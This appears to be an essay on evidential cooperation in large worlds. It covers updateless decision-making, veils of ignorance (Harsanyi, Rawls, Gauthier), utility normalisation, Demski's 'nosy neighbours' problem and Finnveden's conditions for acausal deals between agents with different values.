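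This variant is closer to ECL than the original. Agents in distant civilisations know much about their own circumstances and very little about one another's, and the updated standpoint in Treutlein's model is an interim one. Knowing one's own position therefore need not eliminate all the gains an agent would have expected ex ante. In the variant, the gains remain positive but uneven, at 0.2 for an agent with the less favoured flavour and 1.2 for one with its favourite. An agent who insisted on equal gains would still want to change the weights.

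### When news destroys a bargain

The harm done by learning the flavour resembles an effect known in economics. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, showed that public information can leave a whole community worse off if it arrives before people have traded. For example, suppose one farmer will harvest 100 sacks of corn if the summer is wet and none if it is dry, and another will harvest 100 if it is dry and none if it is wet. Wet and dry summers are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks she gets. If they agree in advance to share the harvest, each gets 50 sacks and a utility of about 7.07. If a reliable forecast comes out before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is only 5.

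Hirshleifer's model is more general. People trade claims to corn that pay out only if a particular state of the world occurs. Announcing the state before trading enriches those who happen to own the right claims, and nobody knows in advance who that will be. People who dislike risk would therefore pay someone who knew the state to keep quiet until they had traded. Once they have traded to the positions they want, they no longer have this reason to avoid the news. If they can also decide what to produce, the announcement lets them invest in the right thing, which may offset the harm.

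The cake agents are trading conditional claims too. On day one, agent 1 in effect agrees to give up its cake if the flavour is vanilla in return for agent 2's cake if it is strawberry. When the machine turns out to make vanilla, what agent 2 offered becomes worthless. Some cooperation continues only because of the 20% bonus for sending cake to the other agent. Without the bonus, swapping would be no better than keeping, and either would be worth 1.5 to each agent, while the day-one plan would still be worth 2.

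But the comparison with insurance is loose. Hirshleifer's traders want to reduce their risk, whereas the day-one plan increases it, leaving each agent with either 0 or 4.4 instead of 1 or 2. The agents accept this because their utility is proportional to the cake they get, so they care only about the average. The plan is more like a bet that benefits both sides, because each agent wins when the prize is worth most to it.

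Never learning the flavour would not help the agents either. If they had to press a button without knowing the flavour, their best symmetric plan would be to swap, which is worth 1.8. They need the information to reach 2.2, because without it they cannot send the cake to the agent who prefers it. But if they learn the flavour before settling the weights and then agree to swap, they still get only 1.8, the same as if they had never learned it. *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper on public information in markets, models a similar trade-off, in which news helps people protect themselves against shocks but leaves them less risk to trade with one another.

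The same thing can happen when a group must agree on a single project. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, considers a railway through two regions. Both must approve it and share the cost, but only the region where a firm later opens a factory will benefit. Say the benefit is worth 1 and each region pays 0.3. While each has an even chance of getting the factory, both expect to gain 0.2 and can agree to build. Once the firm announces its choice, the region without the factory would lose 0.3, so it blocks the railway, even though the two regions together would gain 0.4. Ginzburg finds that such committees sometimes wait too long to decide but never too little, so a deadline is often best for the committee as a whole.

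On day two, agent 1 has something like the losing region's veto, since it can send the cake to itself. Oesterheld therefore concludes that both agents should precommit to equal weights on day one, even though each has a substantial chance of ending up worse off than without a compromise. He draws a similar lesson for ECL. He doubts that the weights would shift much in practice, but he regards any information that would shift them as potentially harmful, and thinks it important to persuade cooperators to become updateless before they come across it.

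## Ignorance of one's circumstances and ignorance of one's values

The suggestion that Ada should choose as though she might have been Bo can mean two things. She might imagine that she and Bo had swapped circumstances but kept their own values. Her expected gain from the compromise, 4.5 units, then consists entirely of relieved suffering. Or she might imagine having Bo's values as well. The figure is still 4.5, but it now combines a gain in art with a loss in relieved suffering, so she needs some way to compare them.

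An agent that adopts the updateless standpoint could be setting aside any of three things:

- its circumstances, such as the flavour its machine makes or what it can do for others
- what its own values tell it about how common those values are, since an agent that finds itself with certain values has some evidence that others like it have them too
- the values themselves.

Setting aside circumstances, or the evidence that one's values provide, changes only the agent's probabilities. If *s* ranges over the possible situations, agent *i* still ranks each policy π by its own utility function:

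*V*ᵢ(π) = Σₛ P(*s*) × *u*ᵢ(π, *s*).

Meacham's version of the policy-based rule, which combines initial probabilities with current utilities, has this form. An agent that sets aside its values no longer has a *u*ᵢ to use. The usual replacement is an average over all the agents *j* that it might be:

*V*(π) = Σⱼ P(*j*) × Σₛ P(*s*) × *u*ⱼ(π, *s*).

This formula adds together the utilities of different agents, which the other one never does.

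### The cake game with identity unknown

Suppose both agents in the cake game know the machine makes vanilla, but neither agent knows whether it is agent 1, who prefers strawberry, or agent 2, who prefers vanilla. Each has an equal chance of being either. Philosophers call this kind of imagined state, in which one chooses without knowing who one will be or what one will value, a *veil of ignorance*.

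| Plan, with a vanilla machine | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average | Average with agent 1's utilities × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its cake | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Swap | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| All cake to agent 2 (the day-one plan) | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| All cake to agent 1 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 11 |

The first three averages are the same as when the agents knew who they were but not the flavour, because each plan gives agent 1 the same amount with a vanilla machine as it would give agent 2 with a strawberry machine. An even chance of being either agent is therefore the same gamble as an even chance of either flavour.

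The last column shows where the two kinds of ignorance differ. A utility function of this sort represents which gambles an agent would accept, so replacing *u*₁ with 10*u*₁ doesn't change agent 1's preferences. But it makes giving all the cake to agent 1 the best of the four plans instead of the worst. If we multiply agent 1's utilities by *k*, the best plan is to give everything to agent 2 when *k* is below about 1.67, to swap when *k* is between 1.67 and 2.4, and to give everything to agent 1 when *k* is higher. Agent 1's weight in the compromise utility function has the same thresholds, because scaling its utilities has the same effect as changing its weight.

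Suppose again that the agents know who they are and are uncertain only about the cake's flavour. Agent 1 expects 1.5 from keeping, 1.8 from swapping, 2.2 from the day-one plan and 3.3 from getting all the cake whatever the flavour. Multiplying Agent 1's utilities by ten gives 15, 18, 22 and 33, which are in the same order, and leaves Agent 2's figures unchanged. The agents would still need some rule for choosing among the efficient plans, and a rule that added up their utilities would need a common scale. But they can tell without a common scale that the day-one plan is better for both of them than the swap.

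### Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for choosing as if one might be anybody. In a 1953 paper, he identified a person's moral judgements with the preferences she would have if she knew nothing about her own position in society. He modelled this ignorance as an equal chance of occupying every position. If she then chooses by expected utility, she ranks each possible state of society *x* by the average utility of its *n* members:

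*w*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σⱼ *u*ⱼ(*x*).

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, compares this with William Vickrey's similar 1945 argument. Vickrey imagined someone choosing between economies without knowing what her income would be in each. She judges every income by her own tastes, so only her circumstances are unknown. In a 1955 footnote, Harsanyi extended the veil from circumstances to values by adding that the observer should also have an equal chance of having each person's "subjective attitudes and tastes".

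The extension requires much harder comparisons. Mongin borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which an observer must decide whether it is worse to be a devout Muslim who eats pork or a devout Hindu who eats beef. Harsanyi thought such questions had objective answers, because if we knew enough psychology, we could work out how much satisfaction someone with a given upbringing and temperament would get from a given situation, and every well-informed observer would agree.

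Mongin grants Harsanyi the psychology but denies that it would make observers agree in their preferences. Predicting how well a life satisfies the person who lives it is different from preferring to live it. In his version of a fable by La Fontaine, a banker would rather be poor and light-hearted like the shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried like the banker, although both understand both lives perfectly. If observers can differ in this way, each observer *i* ends up with a formula of her own,

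*w*ᵢ(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ(*x*),

where *u*ᵢⱼ is her way of representing *j*'s preferences. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the veil in ECL, where partners who can't communicate have to arrive at the same compromise. In the cake game, one impartial observer might put the two agents' utilities on an equal footing and another might count agent 1's tenfold. They would send the cake in opposite directions.

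Mongin also questions the equal chances. Going from complete ignorance to equal probabilities relies on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which many philosophers and statisticians reject. He therefore constructs a version of the argument in which each observer has her own probabilities of being each person. Each observer's weights are then determinate, but they need not be equal and can differ between observers. He concludes that the argument cannot get all the way from impartiality to utilitarianism.

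Oesterheld's argument that the compromise should be a weighted sum relies on a separate theorem by Harsanyi that involves no veil. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that this theorem applies expected utility theory to both individual and moral evaluations and links them by a condition about unanimous preferences. ECL therefore doesn't need a veil to justify adding up the partners' utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and a veil might help to choose them.

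### Rawls and Gauthier

John Rawls used a thicker veil in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the people choosing principles of justice behind it don't know their personal characteristics, their conceptions of the good, or the historical circumstances of their society. They do know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences. Rawls thought they should not assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. He has them use the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) pointed out that he had used essentially the same device before Rawls. He thought it could be very powerful, but only with a satisfactory decision rule, and he did not consider maximin satisfactory.

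People who don't know what they value can't use their own utility functions, so Rawls has them compare shares of *primary goods*, such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. If we treat the amount of cake as a primary good, then with a vanilla machine each agent gets 1 unit by keeping its cake and 1.2 by swapping, whereas giving all the cake to one agent leaves the other with none. Maximin therefore favours the swap. So does maximising the expected amount of cake given an equal chance of being either agent, which is 1.2 units under the swap and 1.1 if one agent gets everything. Both comparisons use amounts of cake, so rescaling anyone's utilities doesn't affect them.

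The drawback is that this measure leaves out who likes vanilla more. It is also hard to find a primary good for distant civilisations. Control over resources may help both someone who wants less suffering and someone who wants more art, but how much it helps depends on what their resources can do where they live.

David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His bargainers know their abilities, circumstances and preferences. He wanted to show that people have reason to accept moral constraints even if they care only about their own aims, so the agreement has to appeal to them as they actually are. His rule for dividing the gains compares what each bargainer concedes:

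relative concession = (most it could claim − what it gets) / (most it could claim − what it gets without a deal).

The bargainers choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

We can apply Gauthier's rule to the vanilla machine if the agents can randomise. Without a deal, agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 2. If neither may end up worse off than that, agent 1 could claim at most about 1.37 and agent 2 at most about 2.73. Under the swap, each concedes 5/11 of what it could have gained. Any other outcome makes one of them concede a larger fraction, so the rule selects the swap. Multiplying agent 1's utilities by ten multiplies both the numerator and denominator of its fraction by ten, so the rule still selects the swap.

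If the agents apply the same rule on day one, when they know their tastes but not the flavour, it selects the day-one plan, because by symmetry that plan is the best outcome that treats them alike. They can therefore get the full benefit of not knowing the flavour without comparing their utilities. If they also did not know their tastes, they would gain nothing further and would need a common scale for their utilities.

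### Putting different agents on one scale

Oesterheld considers Harsanyi's proposal to give everyone's utilities equal weight. He thinks updatelessness lends some appeal to the veil of ignorance argument for it, because both involve choosing without information about one's own position. But he doubts that equal weights mean much on their own. If an agent values strawberry cake four times as much as vanilla, we can write its utility as 4*s* + *v* or as 400*s* + 100*v*, and the second form gives it a hundred times as much influence on the total. He says that removing the weights may just be "passing the buck" to whoever chooses the scale.

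The rule that so disadvantages the millionaire, which scales every utility function to run from 0 to 1, can be unfair even to agents with equal resources. Oesterheld imagines one agent who cares overwhelmingly about a state of the world that is rarely attainable, and another who just divides outcomes into good and bad. Suppose that in 99 of 100 decisions, the first agent's options differ by 0.01 on its scale while the second's differ by 0.3. The second agent then gets its way in all 99, and the first has comparable influence only when its favourite state is attainable.

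Variance normalisation avoids this kind of imbalance. Oesterheld cites a proof by Owen Cotton-Barratt that, under certain assumptions, it is the only method that gives everyone equal voting power. But variance depends on which outcomes we count as possible. If we consider only a vanilla machine, normalising doubles agent 1's utilities, and someone with an equal chance of being either agent would then choose the swap. If we consider both flavours, the variances are already equal and she would choose the day-one plan. So even when she doesn't know which agent she is, her choice depends on whether she also sets aside her knowledge of the flavour, because that affects how the utilities are scaled.

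Oesterheld also mentions his earlier idea of accepting any method of deriving utility functions that is not deliberately biased. He finds this especially promising when nobody yet knows whom the method will favour. Ignorance helps more modestly here, since the agents still know their values and judge the method by them. They can all accept it because none of them can predict whether it will disadvantage them.

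### Nosy neighbours

*Geometric UDT*, a 2025 essay by Abram Demski, describes another difficulty for an agent that sets aside its values, presenting it as a problem for AI systems that have to learn what their makers value. Suppose the makers value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and an updateless system will find out which within seconds of starting up. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The policy of making whatever they turn out to value has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies. So far, the system does what its makers would want.

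The calculation assumed that each set of values concerns only the world in which the makers hold it. The essay calls values *nosy neighbours* if they also concern what happens in worlds where the makers hold different ones. If both sets of values apply equally to both worlds, making rainbows everywhere is worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, while matching the makers' values is still worth 95. The system will therefore make rainbows even after learning that its makers value puppies.

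In fact, only the rainbow values need to be nosy. Making rainbows in the puppy world then adds ½ × 100 = 50 to the total, while making puppies there adds ½ × 90 = 45, whether or not the puppy values extend to the rainbow world. The result also depends on how we scale the two sets of values. If we rescaled the puppy values so that puppies were worth 110, and both sets of values were nosy, the system would make puppies everywhere.

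The essay suggests that someone could care about a world that isn't real by caring about what happens in detailed simulations or mathematical structures that describe it. ECL doesn't require this, because its participants already care about real places where agents have other values. Ada wants less suffering in Bo's world as well as in her own, and presumably she would also want less suffering in a world where she had grown up to love only art. Values like hers are inherently "nosy", in that they extend to places where nobody holds them. A veil over values would give them influence over every place they extend to, including those.

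One reader of the essay replied that making rainbows everywhere is the right answer. The reader argued that if neither set of values depends on which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski answered that it depends on what the even odds represent. If the makers care half about each, the reader is right. But if they have one set of true values and don't know which, a world full of rainbows could be an avoidable catastrophe. Neither description fits Ada. She knows that she wants less suffering, so if she gives even odds to having Bo's values, she isn't expressing doubt about her own, and she doesn't already care half about art.

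Demski proposes treating the choice as a bargain between the possible values. The system would choose the policy that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would get if the system updated. Multiplying one set of utilities by ten would then multiply every product by ten, leaving the ranking of policies unchanged. In the puppy example, no change from matching the makers' values could benefit both sets of values, so the system would make puppies for makers who value puppies.

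### A veil between generations

Even a veil that hides only circumstances can be hard to maintain, because the options may reveal who is choosing. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, examine this problem for theories on which justice consists of the principles self-interested people would choose behind a veil. Suppose the choosers must decide whether the first generation should save. If it saves, a second generation will live much better than the first ever could; otherwise, the first generation will have no descendants.

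A chooser who believes that her decision brings about one of these outcomes can work out which generation she belongs to. Later generations exist only if she decides in favour of saving, but she exists whatever she decides, so she must belong to the first. Because she wants the highest standard of living for herself, she decides against saving.

Gustafsson and Mogensen drop the assumption that the choosers think their agreement causes society to have the principles they agree on. Their alternative, the Evidential View, treats the agreement only as evidence of which principles society has. If the choosers also follow evidential decision theory, the inference fails. A chooser who decides for saving gets evidence that the first generation saved, so she may well belong to the second. Causal decision theorists in the same position would have no reason to prefer one principle to another.

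The change also explains why people who know they all belong to the same generation would agree to save for the next. They can't affect what their ancestors did. But the theory assumes that everyone, past and future, complies with the chosen principles, so choosing a principle of saving is evidence that earlier generations saved for them. This is very close to the reasoning behind ECL, except that it relies on full compliance instead of a strong correlation. It avoids the problem of a common scale because the choosers all want a high standard of living, and the veil hides only which generation they belong to.

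They still have to decide what an equal chance of being anyone amounts to when the number of people is uncertain. In one of Gustafsson and Mogensen's examples, not saving gives the first generation a well-being of 5. Saving gives it 1, with a 50% chance that a second generation of the same size will exist and have 13. There are at least three ways to value saving:

- Give each possible generation equal weight, using what it can expect if it exists: (1 + 13)/2 = 7.
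- Treat the three possible positions (first generation with a successor, second generation, first generation without a successor) as equally likely: (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5.
- Take the chance event first, then an equal chance of being in each generation that exists: ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4.

Saving is therefore better than not saving, exactly as good, or worse, depending on the method. Gustafsson and Mogensen choose the method that gives 4, which ranks prospects by their expected average well-being. The other two methods can recommend plans that are worse for everyone whatever happens. In one sequence of choices, the method that gives 7 leaves the only generation with 2 or 10, depending on a chance event, although another available plan would have given it 3 or 11. The same ambiguity would affect a veil over values in ECL, since nobody knows how many distant agents hold each set of values.

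### Whether rationality requires a veil over values

Harsanyi believed that his conclusion needed little moral input. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his remark that average utility follows "without any additional ethical postulates" from the rationality of impersonal preferences. Mongin's analysis partly supports him, because it treats the equal-chance assumption as a claim about how to reason under ignorance. The clearly ethical premise, on this analysis, is that the observer must accept each person's own preferences when imagining herself in that person's place. But both assumptions apply to someone who is already behind the veil, so they give someone who knows her own values no reason to go behind it. Harsanyi himself distinguished a person's moral preferences from her ordinary ones and introduced the veil to describe the moral ones.

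Rawls was more open about the moral content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his choosers as rational calculators within a framework that comes from a widely shared concept of justice. Gustafsson and Mogensen quote his statement that he wanted to define the choosers' situation "so that we get the desired solution".

The argument from precommitment doesn't fill the gap either. On day one, agent 1 has a reason to bind itself because it likes the day-one plan by its own tastes. When the flavour is known and only its identity is in question, agent 1 would be giving up cake for the sake of someone it might have been, and it would get nothing it values in return. Even if agent 1 had existed before it had any tastes, it would not have preferred one plan to another then. To make it prefer the plan with the highest average, we would have to give it a further value, the desire that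 whatever tastes it ends up with be satisfied, as measured on some particular scale.

Some people do have such a value. Someone who is unsure what really matters may want to promote it, whatever it turns out to be. She can reasonably choose a policy before making up her mind, though she must still decide how to compare the possibilities. Others may accept impartiality between value systems as a moral principle, and a veil over values is a natural way for them to work out what that principle requires.

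But if Ada accepted that principle with equal weights, she would give up her 1 unit to produce 10 for Bo whether or not her choice was evidence about anyone else's. Evidence of reciprocation matters in ECL because it gives agents a reason, based on their own values, to help one another. A veil over values replaces that reason with a moral commitment to impartiality, which many of the agents ECL is meant to persuade don't share.

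## Who counts as a partner once the differences are known

*Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* adopts the common rule of thumb that one should benefit the values of people whose decisions might correlate with one's own. From the updated standpoint, this rule includes too many people. An agent that knows what it values and what it can do has reason to help only if helping is strong enough evidence of a gain for its own values. How strong the evidence must be depends on what each side can do for the other. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden derives the condition for agents who differ in their values, their abilities and how much they give up by helping.

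### A deal between two agents

Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can send Alice any sum he likes. Neither sees the other's choice first. Alice thinks Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to keep a deal if she keeps it, and Bob thinks the same about Alice. If the deal has Bob send *x* dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5*x* − 1 by taking part and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − *x*. Both expect to gain if *x* is between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33 as the most natural figure, because it gives each the same expected gain of about 17 cents.

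In general, let agent 1 give up *l*₁ units of its own utility to provide *g*₂ units to agent 2. Agent 2 gives up *kl*₂ to provide *kg*₁, where *k* is the size of its contribution. Write *c*₁₂ for the correlation as agent 1 judges it and *c*₂₁ for the correlation as agent 2 judges it. The deal is good for agent 1 if

*c*₁₂ × *kg*₁ > *l*₁,

and good for agent 2 if

*c*₂₁ × *g*₂ > *kl*₂.

So *k* has to be larger than *l*₁/(*c*₁₂*g*₁) and smaller than *c*₂₁*g*₂/*l*₂. There is room between these limits exactly when

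*c*₁₂ × *c*₂₁ × (*g*₂/*l*₁) × (*g*₁/*l*₂) > 1.

The left side is the product of the two correlations and the two benefit-to-cost ratios. For Alice and Bob it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. For Ada and Bo it is zero, since Bo can do nothing for her.

The condition doesn't require a common scale for the agents' utilities. Doubling all of agent 1's utilities doubles both *g*₁ and *l*₁, which leaves the product unchanged. The agents need a common scale only if they want to use equal gains to choose among the acceptable values of *k*.

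### Many agents on each side

Finnveden's main example has one agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, and another that wants staples. The paperclip maximiser lives where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1, so it can make six staples for each paperclip it forgoes. Where the staple maximiser lives, both cost $6, so it can make one paperclip for each staple it forgoes. Each puts the correlation at 0.1. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, far below 1, so they have no deal to make.

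Now suppose the universe contains huge numbers of both kinds of agent, in the same two situations. The correlation is still 0.1 between agents with different values, and it is 0.2 between agents with the same values. When a paperclip maximiser decides to make staples, it gets evidence that many others like it are making staples too. The paperclips they forgo are also a loss by its values, and they far outnumber the paperclips it forgoes itself.

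Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of agents on each side, and let *c*₁₁ and *c*₂₂ be the correlations within each side. The deal is good for the paperclip maximisers if

*n*₂ × *c*₁₂ × *kg*₁ > *n*₁ × *c*₁₁ × *l*₁,

and good for the staple maximisers if

*n*₁ × *c*₂₁ × *g*₂ > *n*₂ × *c*₂₂ × *kl*₂.

Solving for *k* as before gives the condition

(*c*₁₂ × *c*₂₁)/(*c*₁₁ × *c*₂₂) × (*g*₂/*l*₁) × (*g*₁/*l*₂) > 1.

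In the example, this is (0.01/0.04) × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible. If the two sides are equally numerous, each staple maximiser has to give up between two and three staples for every paperclip a paperclip maximiser gives up.

The two-agent condition is the special case in which *c*₁₁ and *c*₂₂ both equal 1, because a lone agent is certain to bear the whole loss from its decision. A correlation of 0.1 with the other side is small if the correlation within an agent's own side is 1, but it is half as large if that correlation is 0.2.

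The population sizes cancel because the deal can be lopsided. If there were ten times as many paperclip maximisers, each of them could give up a tenth as much. This qualifies the earlier point that a weak correlation is enough if there are many correlated agents. In the donation game, each player cared about a different bank account, so adding players multiplied what a cooperator could expect to receive while her cost stayed at $5. In a large universe, many agents share a cooperator's values, so adding more agents of every kind multiplies what those values lose from cooperation as well as what they gain.

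Who counts as a partner therefore depends on how strongly an agent correlates with those who have other values compared with those who share its own. Finnveden is fairly convinced that the combined ratio (*c*₁₂ × *c*₂₁)/(*c*₁₁ × *c*₂₂) is below 1 in all reasonable situations, since a decision is usually better evidence about more similar agents, but he has no proof. In his example, someone who thinks that evidential decision theory is rare among people but common among AI systems might correlate more with the average AI system than with the average person. The AI systems would then correlate correspondingly less with people than with one another, so the combined ratio should still be below 1.

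Who can be a partner depends on how much weaker the correlation across values is than the correlation within values. If it is half as strong on both sides, the two benefit-to-cost ratios must multiply to more than 4. If it is a tenth as strong, the product must be more than 100, and if it is a hundredth as strong, more than 10,000. In Oesterheld's example, an agent could give up 1 unit of her own value for 100 units of other people's. A partner with an equally good opportunity would bring the product to exactly 10,000, so the two could cooperate as long as the correlation across values was more than one hundredth as strong as the correlation within values.

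The derivation assumes that everyone agrees on how many agents of each kind there are. Finnveden points out that they may disagree if each agent takes its own existence as evidence that its kind is common. Suppose the paperclip maximisers conclude that they are twice as numerous as the staple maximisers, and the staple maximisers conclude the reverse. The paperclip maximisers will then want the staple maximisers to forgo more than four staples for each paperclip, but the staple maximisers will forgo fewer than 1.5, so no deal is possible. If both sides set this evidence aside and started from a shared prior on which they were equally numerous, any figure between two and three would again suit them both.

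### Whether correlations reach across values

Oesterheld argues that an agent's values and its way of making decisions can vary independently, because a decision theory concerns how to pursue goals, whatever they are. He imagines a donation game for twenty sadists whose payoffs are hours of torturing someone rather than money. If they reason alike, cooperating gets each of them more of what they want, though a decent person would hope they all defect. As a real example, he notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory but have very different values. Oesterheld allows that values and decision methods may be correlated to some extent in practice, but he thinks it very unlikely that the correlation is strong enough to make ECL much less important.

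Agents with different values can accept the same decision theory, but two people who both accept evidential decision theory may still disagree about whether it implies that they should help anyone. A deal between them depends on how strongly their actual decisions are correlated, and on how that compares with the correlation among people who share their values.

DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide the choices of humans or early AI systems, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too. He suspects that correlations largely follow values, and his 2025 essay sketches a model of decision-making to support this. In an earlier comment, he gave a related argument, which he credits to Sylvester Kollin, about functional decision theory. An agent following that theory is supposed to assume that everyone else who follows it will make the same choice in the same problem. But a real agent can't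 do all the calculations the theory requires, so it has to approximate them. It also has to choose how to turn what it perceives into the concepts it reasons with. Two agents are extremely unlikely to do all this in exactly the same way unless they are exact copies. Exact copies have the same values, so they may need to coordinate but have nothing to trade.

The argument makes it hard to see how one agent's choice could logically determine what a very different agent does. It is weaker against correlations that come in degrees, which don't require the agents to be copies of each other.

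In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Jim Buhler gives a reason to think that correlations in general tend to follow values. He argues that two agents' decisions correlate only if the agents have compatible decision theories, form beliefs in similar ways and have compatible evidence. If they meet these conditions, the most likely explanation is that they share an origin, such as the same genes, experiences or mental architecture, which will also have influenced what they value. Buhler compares them to two animals that look and behave alike. Such animals are usually related, and it is much rarer for unrelated species to evolve a close resemblance. He regards DiGiovanni's version of the case as better than his own.

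Buhler also argues that correlation is fragile. A person may respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it, so even versions of her on different days might not correlate. Fragility alone doesn't count against a deal. It weakens her correlation with people who share her values as well as with people who don't, and if it weakens both in the same proportion, the ratio between them stays the same. The argument from shared origins is more damaging because it lowers the ratio.

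He grants in a footnote that the gains might still be large if only a tiny share of correlated agents had other values, provided there were enormously many agents. Finnveden's result gives little support to this possibility. A bigger universe increases the value of a deal that is already worthwhile, but it can't make a bad deal worthwhile, because the losses grow in the same proportion as the gains.

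There is little evidence about how tightly a shared origin ties values to ways of reasoning. People with similar upbringings disagree about how much art matters compared with suffering, so the tie is not complete. It seems reasonable to expect a correlation ratio well below 1 but above zero. An updated agent would then have partners with other values only where each side can help the other while giving up very little. She would also have trouble working out who they are. As Buhler notes, the agents who correlate with her are probably not a representative sample of all the agents willing to cooperate on evidential grounds, so she can't simply average the values of that whole group.

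### Correlations that nobody can check

Agents may also disagree about how strong a correlation is, with no way to settle the disagreement. This is because a correlation is the difference between two conditional probabilities, and only one of the two conditions comes true, whatever the agent chooses.

Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $3, and he can do the same for her. Two forecasters agree that Bob has a 60% chance of paying if she pays. If she doesn't pay, one puts his chance at 20% and the other at 55%. On the first forecast the correlation is 0.4, and Alice expects to gain 20 cents by paying. On the second it is 0.05, and she expects to lose 85 cents. If she pays, Bob's choice is a test only of the 60% figure, on which the forecasters agree. She never finds out which of them was right about what he would have done if she hadn't paid, and it isn't clear what would make either of them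 right.

A forecaster who has done well on conditions that came true deserves some trust on conditions that didn't, because people assess both with the same habits of thought. But two forecasters with equally good records can still disagree about the untested cases. Distant agents have even less to go on, since they never observe each other's choices. Oesterheld suggests that there probably are correct answers about how decisions correlate, though they probably depend on one's prior. Buhler also treats correlation as an objective fact. He acknowledges that this is controversial, and expects his conclusions to hold either way.

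The lack of an objective standard matters because a deal depends on both sides' estimates. If the staple maximisers judged their correlation with the paperclip maximisers to be 0.05 instead of 0.1, the product would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and there would be no deal, even if neither side had made a detectable mistake. An agent looking for partners therefore has to estimate how other agents estimate correlations.

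### The donation ladder

In Finnveden's examples, each side helps the other directly, but Oesterheld shows that evidential cooperation doesn't need this. Imagine six people in a circle, each of whom can either give $5 to her successor or keep $2 for herself. Nobody can repay the person who helps her, but each has a reason to give if her giving is strong enough evidence that her predecessor gives too. In the same way, Ada could have a reason to help Bo, who can do nothing for her, if her helping were evidence that some third agent would help her.

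Oesterheld also describes Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that universes governed by computable laws contain none. The inhabitants of those universes care about what happens in his, so he can help them, but nothing they do in their own universes matters to him. Luca still has a reason to help them if doing so makes it more likely that agents elsewhere, who can serve his values, will serve them.

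The donation ladder is the same game as the circle but with a beginning and an end. Each player on a long list can cooperate, which gives the next player $5, or defect, which gives herself $2.

Suppose there are 100 players and none knows her position. Each player has a 99/100 chance of having a predecessor. If the correlation between the players' choices is *c*, cooperating raises the amount she expects to receive by 0.99 × $5*c* and costs her $2. She should cooperate if *c* is above about 0.404. With perfect correlation, she expects $4.95 from cooperating and $2 from defecting.

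Now suppose everyone learns her position before choosing. No. 1 knows that nobody can give her anything, so she defects and keeps her $2. No. 2 can work this out, so her own choice is no longer evidence about No. 1's, and she defects too. The same reasoning applies to No. 3 and so on down the list, until all 100 players have defected.

Oesterheld thinks that players further down might escape this. No. 42 could choose not to think about the first 41 players and rely on the fact that No. 41 is in almost the same position as her. This is a precarious basis for cooperation because it lasts only while she avoids an obvious line of thought. She might have a better reason to cooperate if she doubted that everyone before her would follow the chain to its end. Her choice could then still be some evidence about No. 41's, though the correlation would have to be above 0.4 to justify cooperating.

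An updateless player asks which policy would have been best before she learned her position. If the players' choices of policy are perfectly correlated, the best policy is to cooperate in every position except the last, where cooperating helps nobody.

| | No. 1 | Nos. 2 to 99 | No. 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions unknown, all cooperate | $0 | $5 | $5 | $4.95 |
| Positions known, all updated | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
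| Positions known, all updateless | $0 | $5 | $7 | $4.97 |

Learning their positions costs updated players almost $3 each on average. It slightly benefits updateless players, because No. 100 can keep her $2 without making anyone else worse off. But No. 1 gives up $2 knowing she will get nothing in return.

Oesterheld finds the same structure among civilisations of unequal power. A civilisation that meets a weaker one could destroy it and take its resources. If the first doesn't know where it ranks, it has a reason to hold back, because doing so is evidence that stronger civilisations will spare it. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest would be in No. 1's position and would have no such reason unless it was updateless or had already committed itself.

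### Partners in a policy

On the updated standpoint, No. 1 has no partners, because she can't gain from anyone's cooperation. On the updateless standpoint, an agent's partners are those who would adopt the same policy from a similar starting point, including agents who now know that they can only lose by following it.

Ada passes this test if she and Bo each choose as though they might have been in the other's circumstances. Under a policy of giving, Ada then has an even chance of losing 1 unit and an even chance of gaining 10 if Bo adopts the policy too. If adopting the policy raises her probability that Bo adopts it by *d*, she should adopt it when ½ × 10*d* > ½ × 1, or *d* > 0.1.

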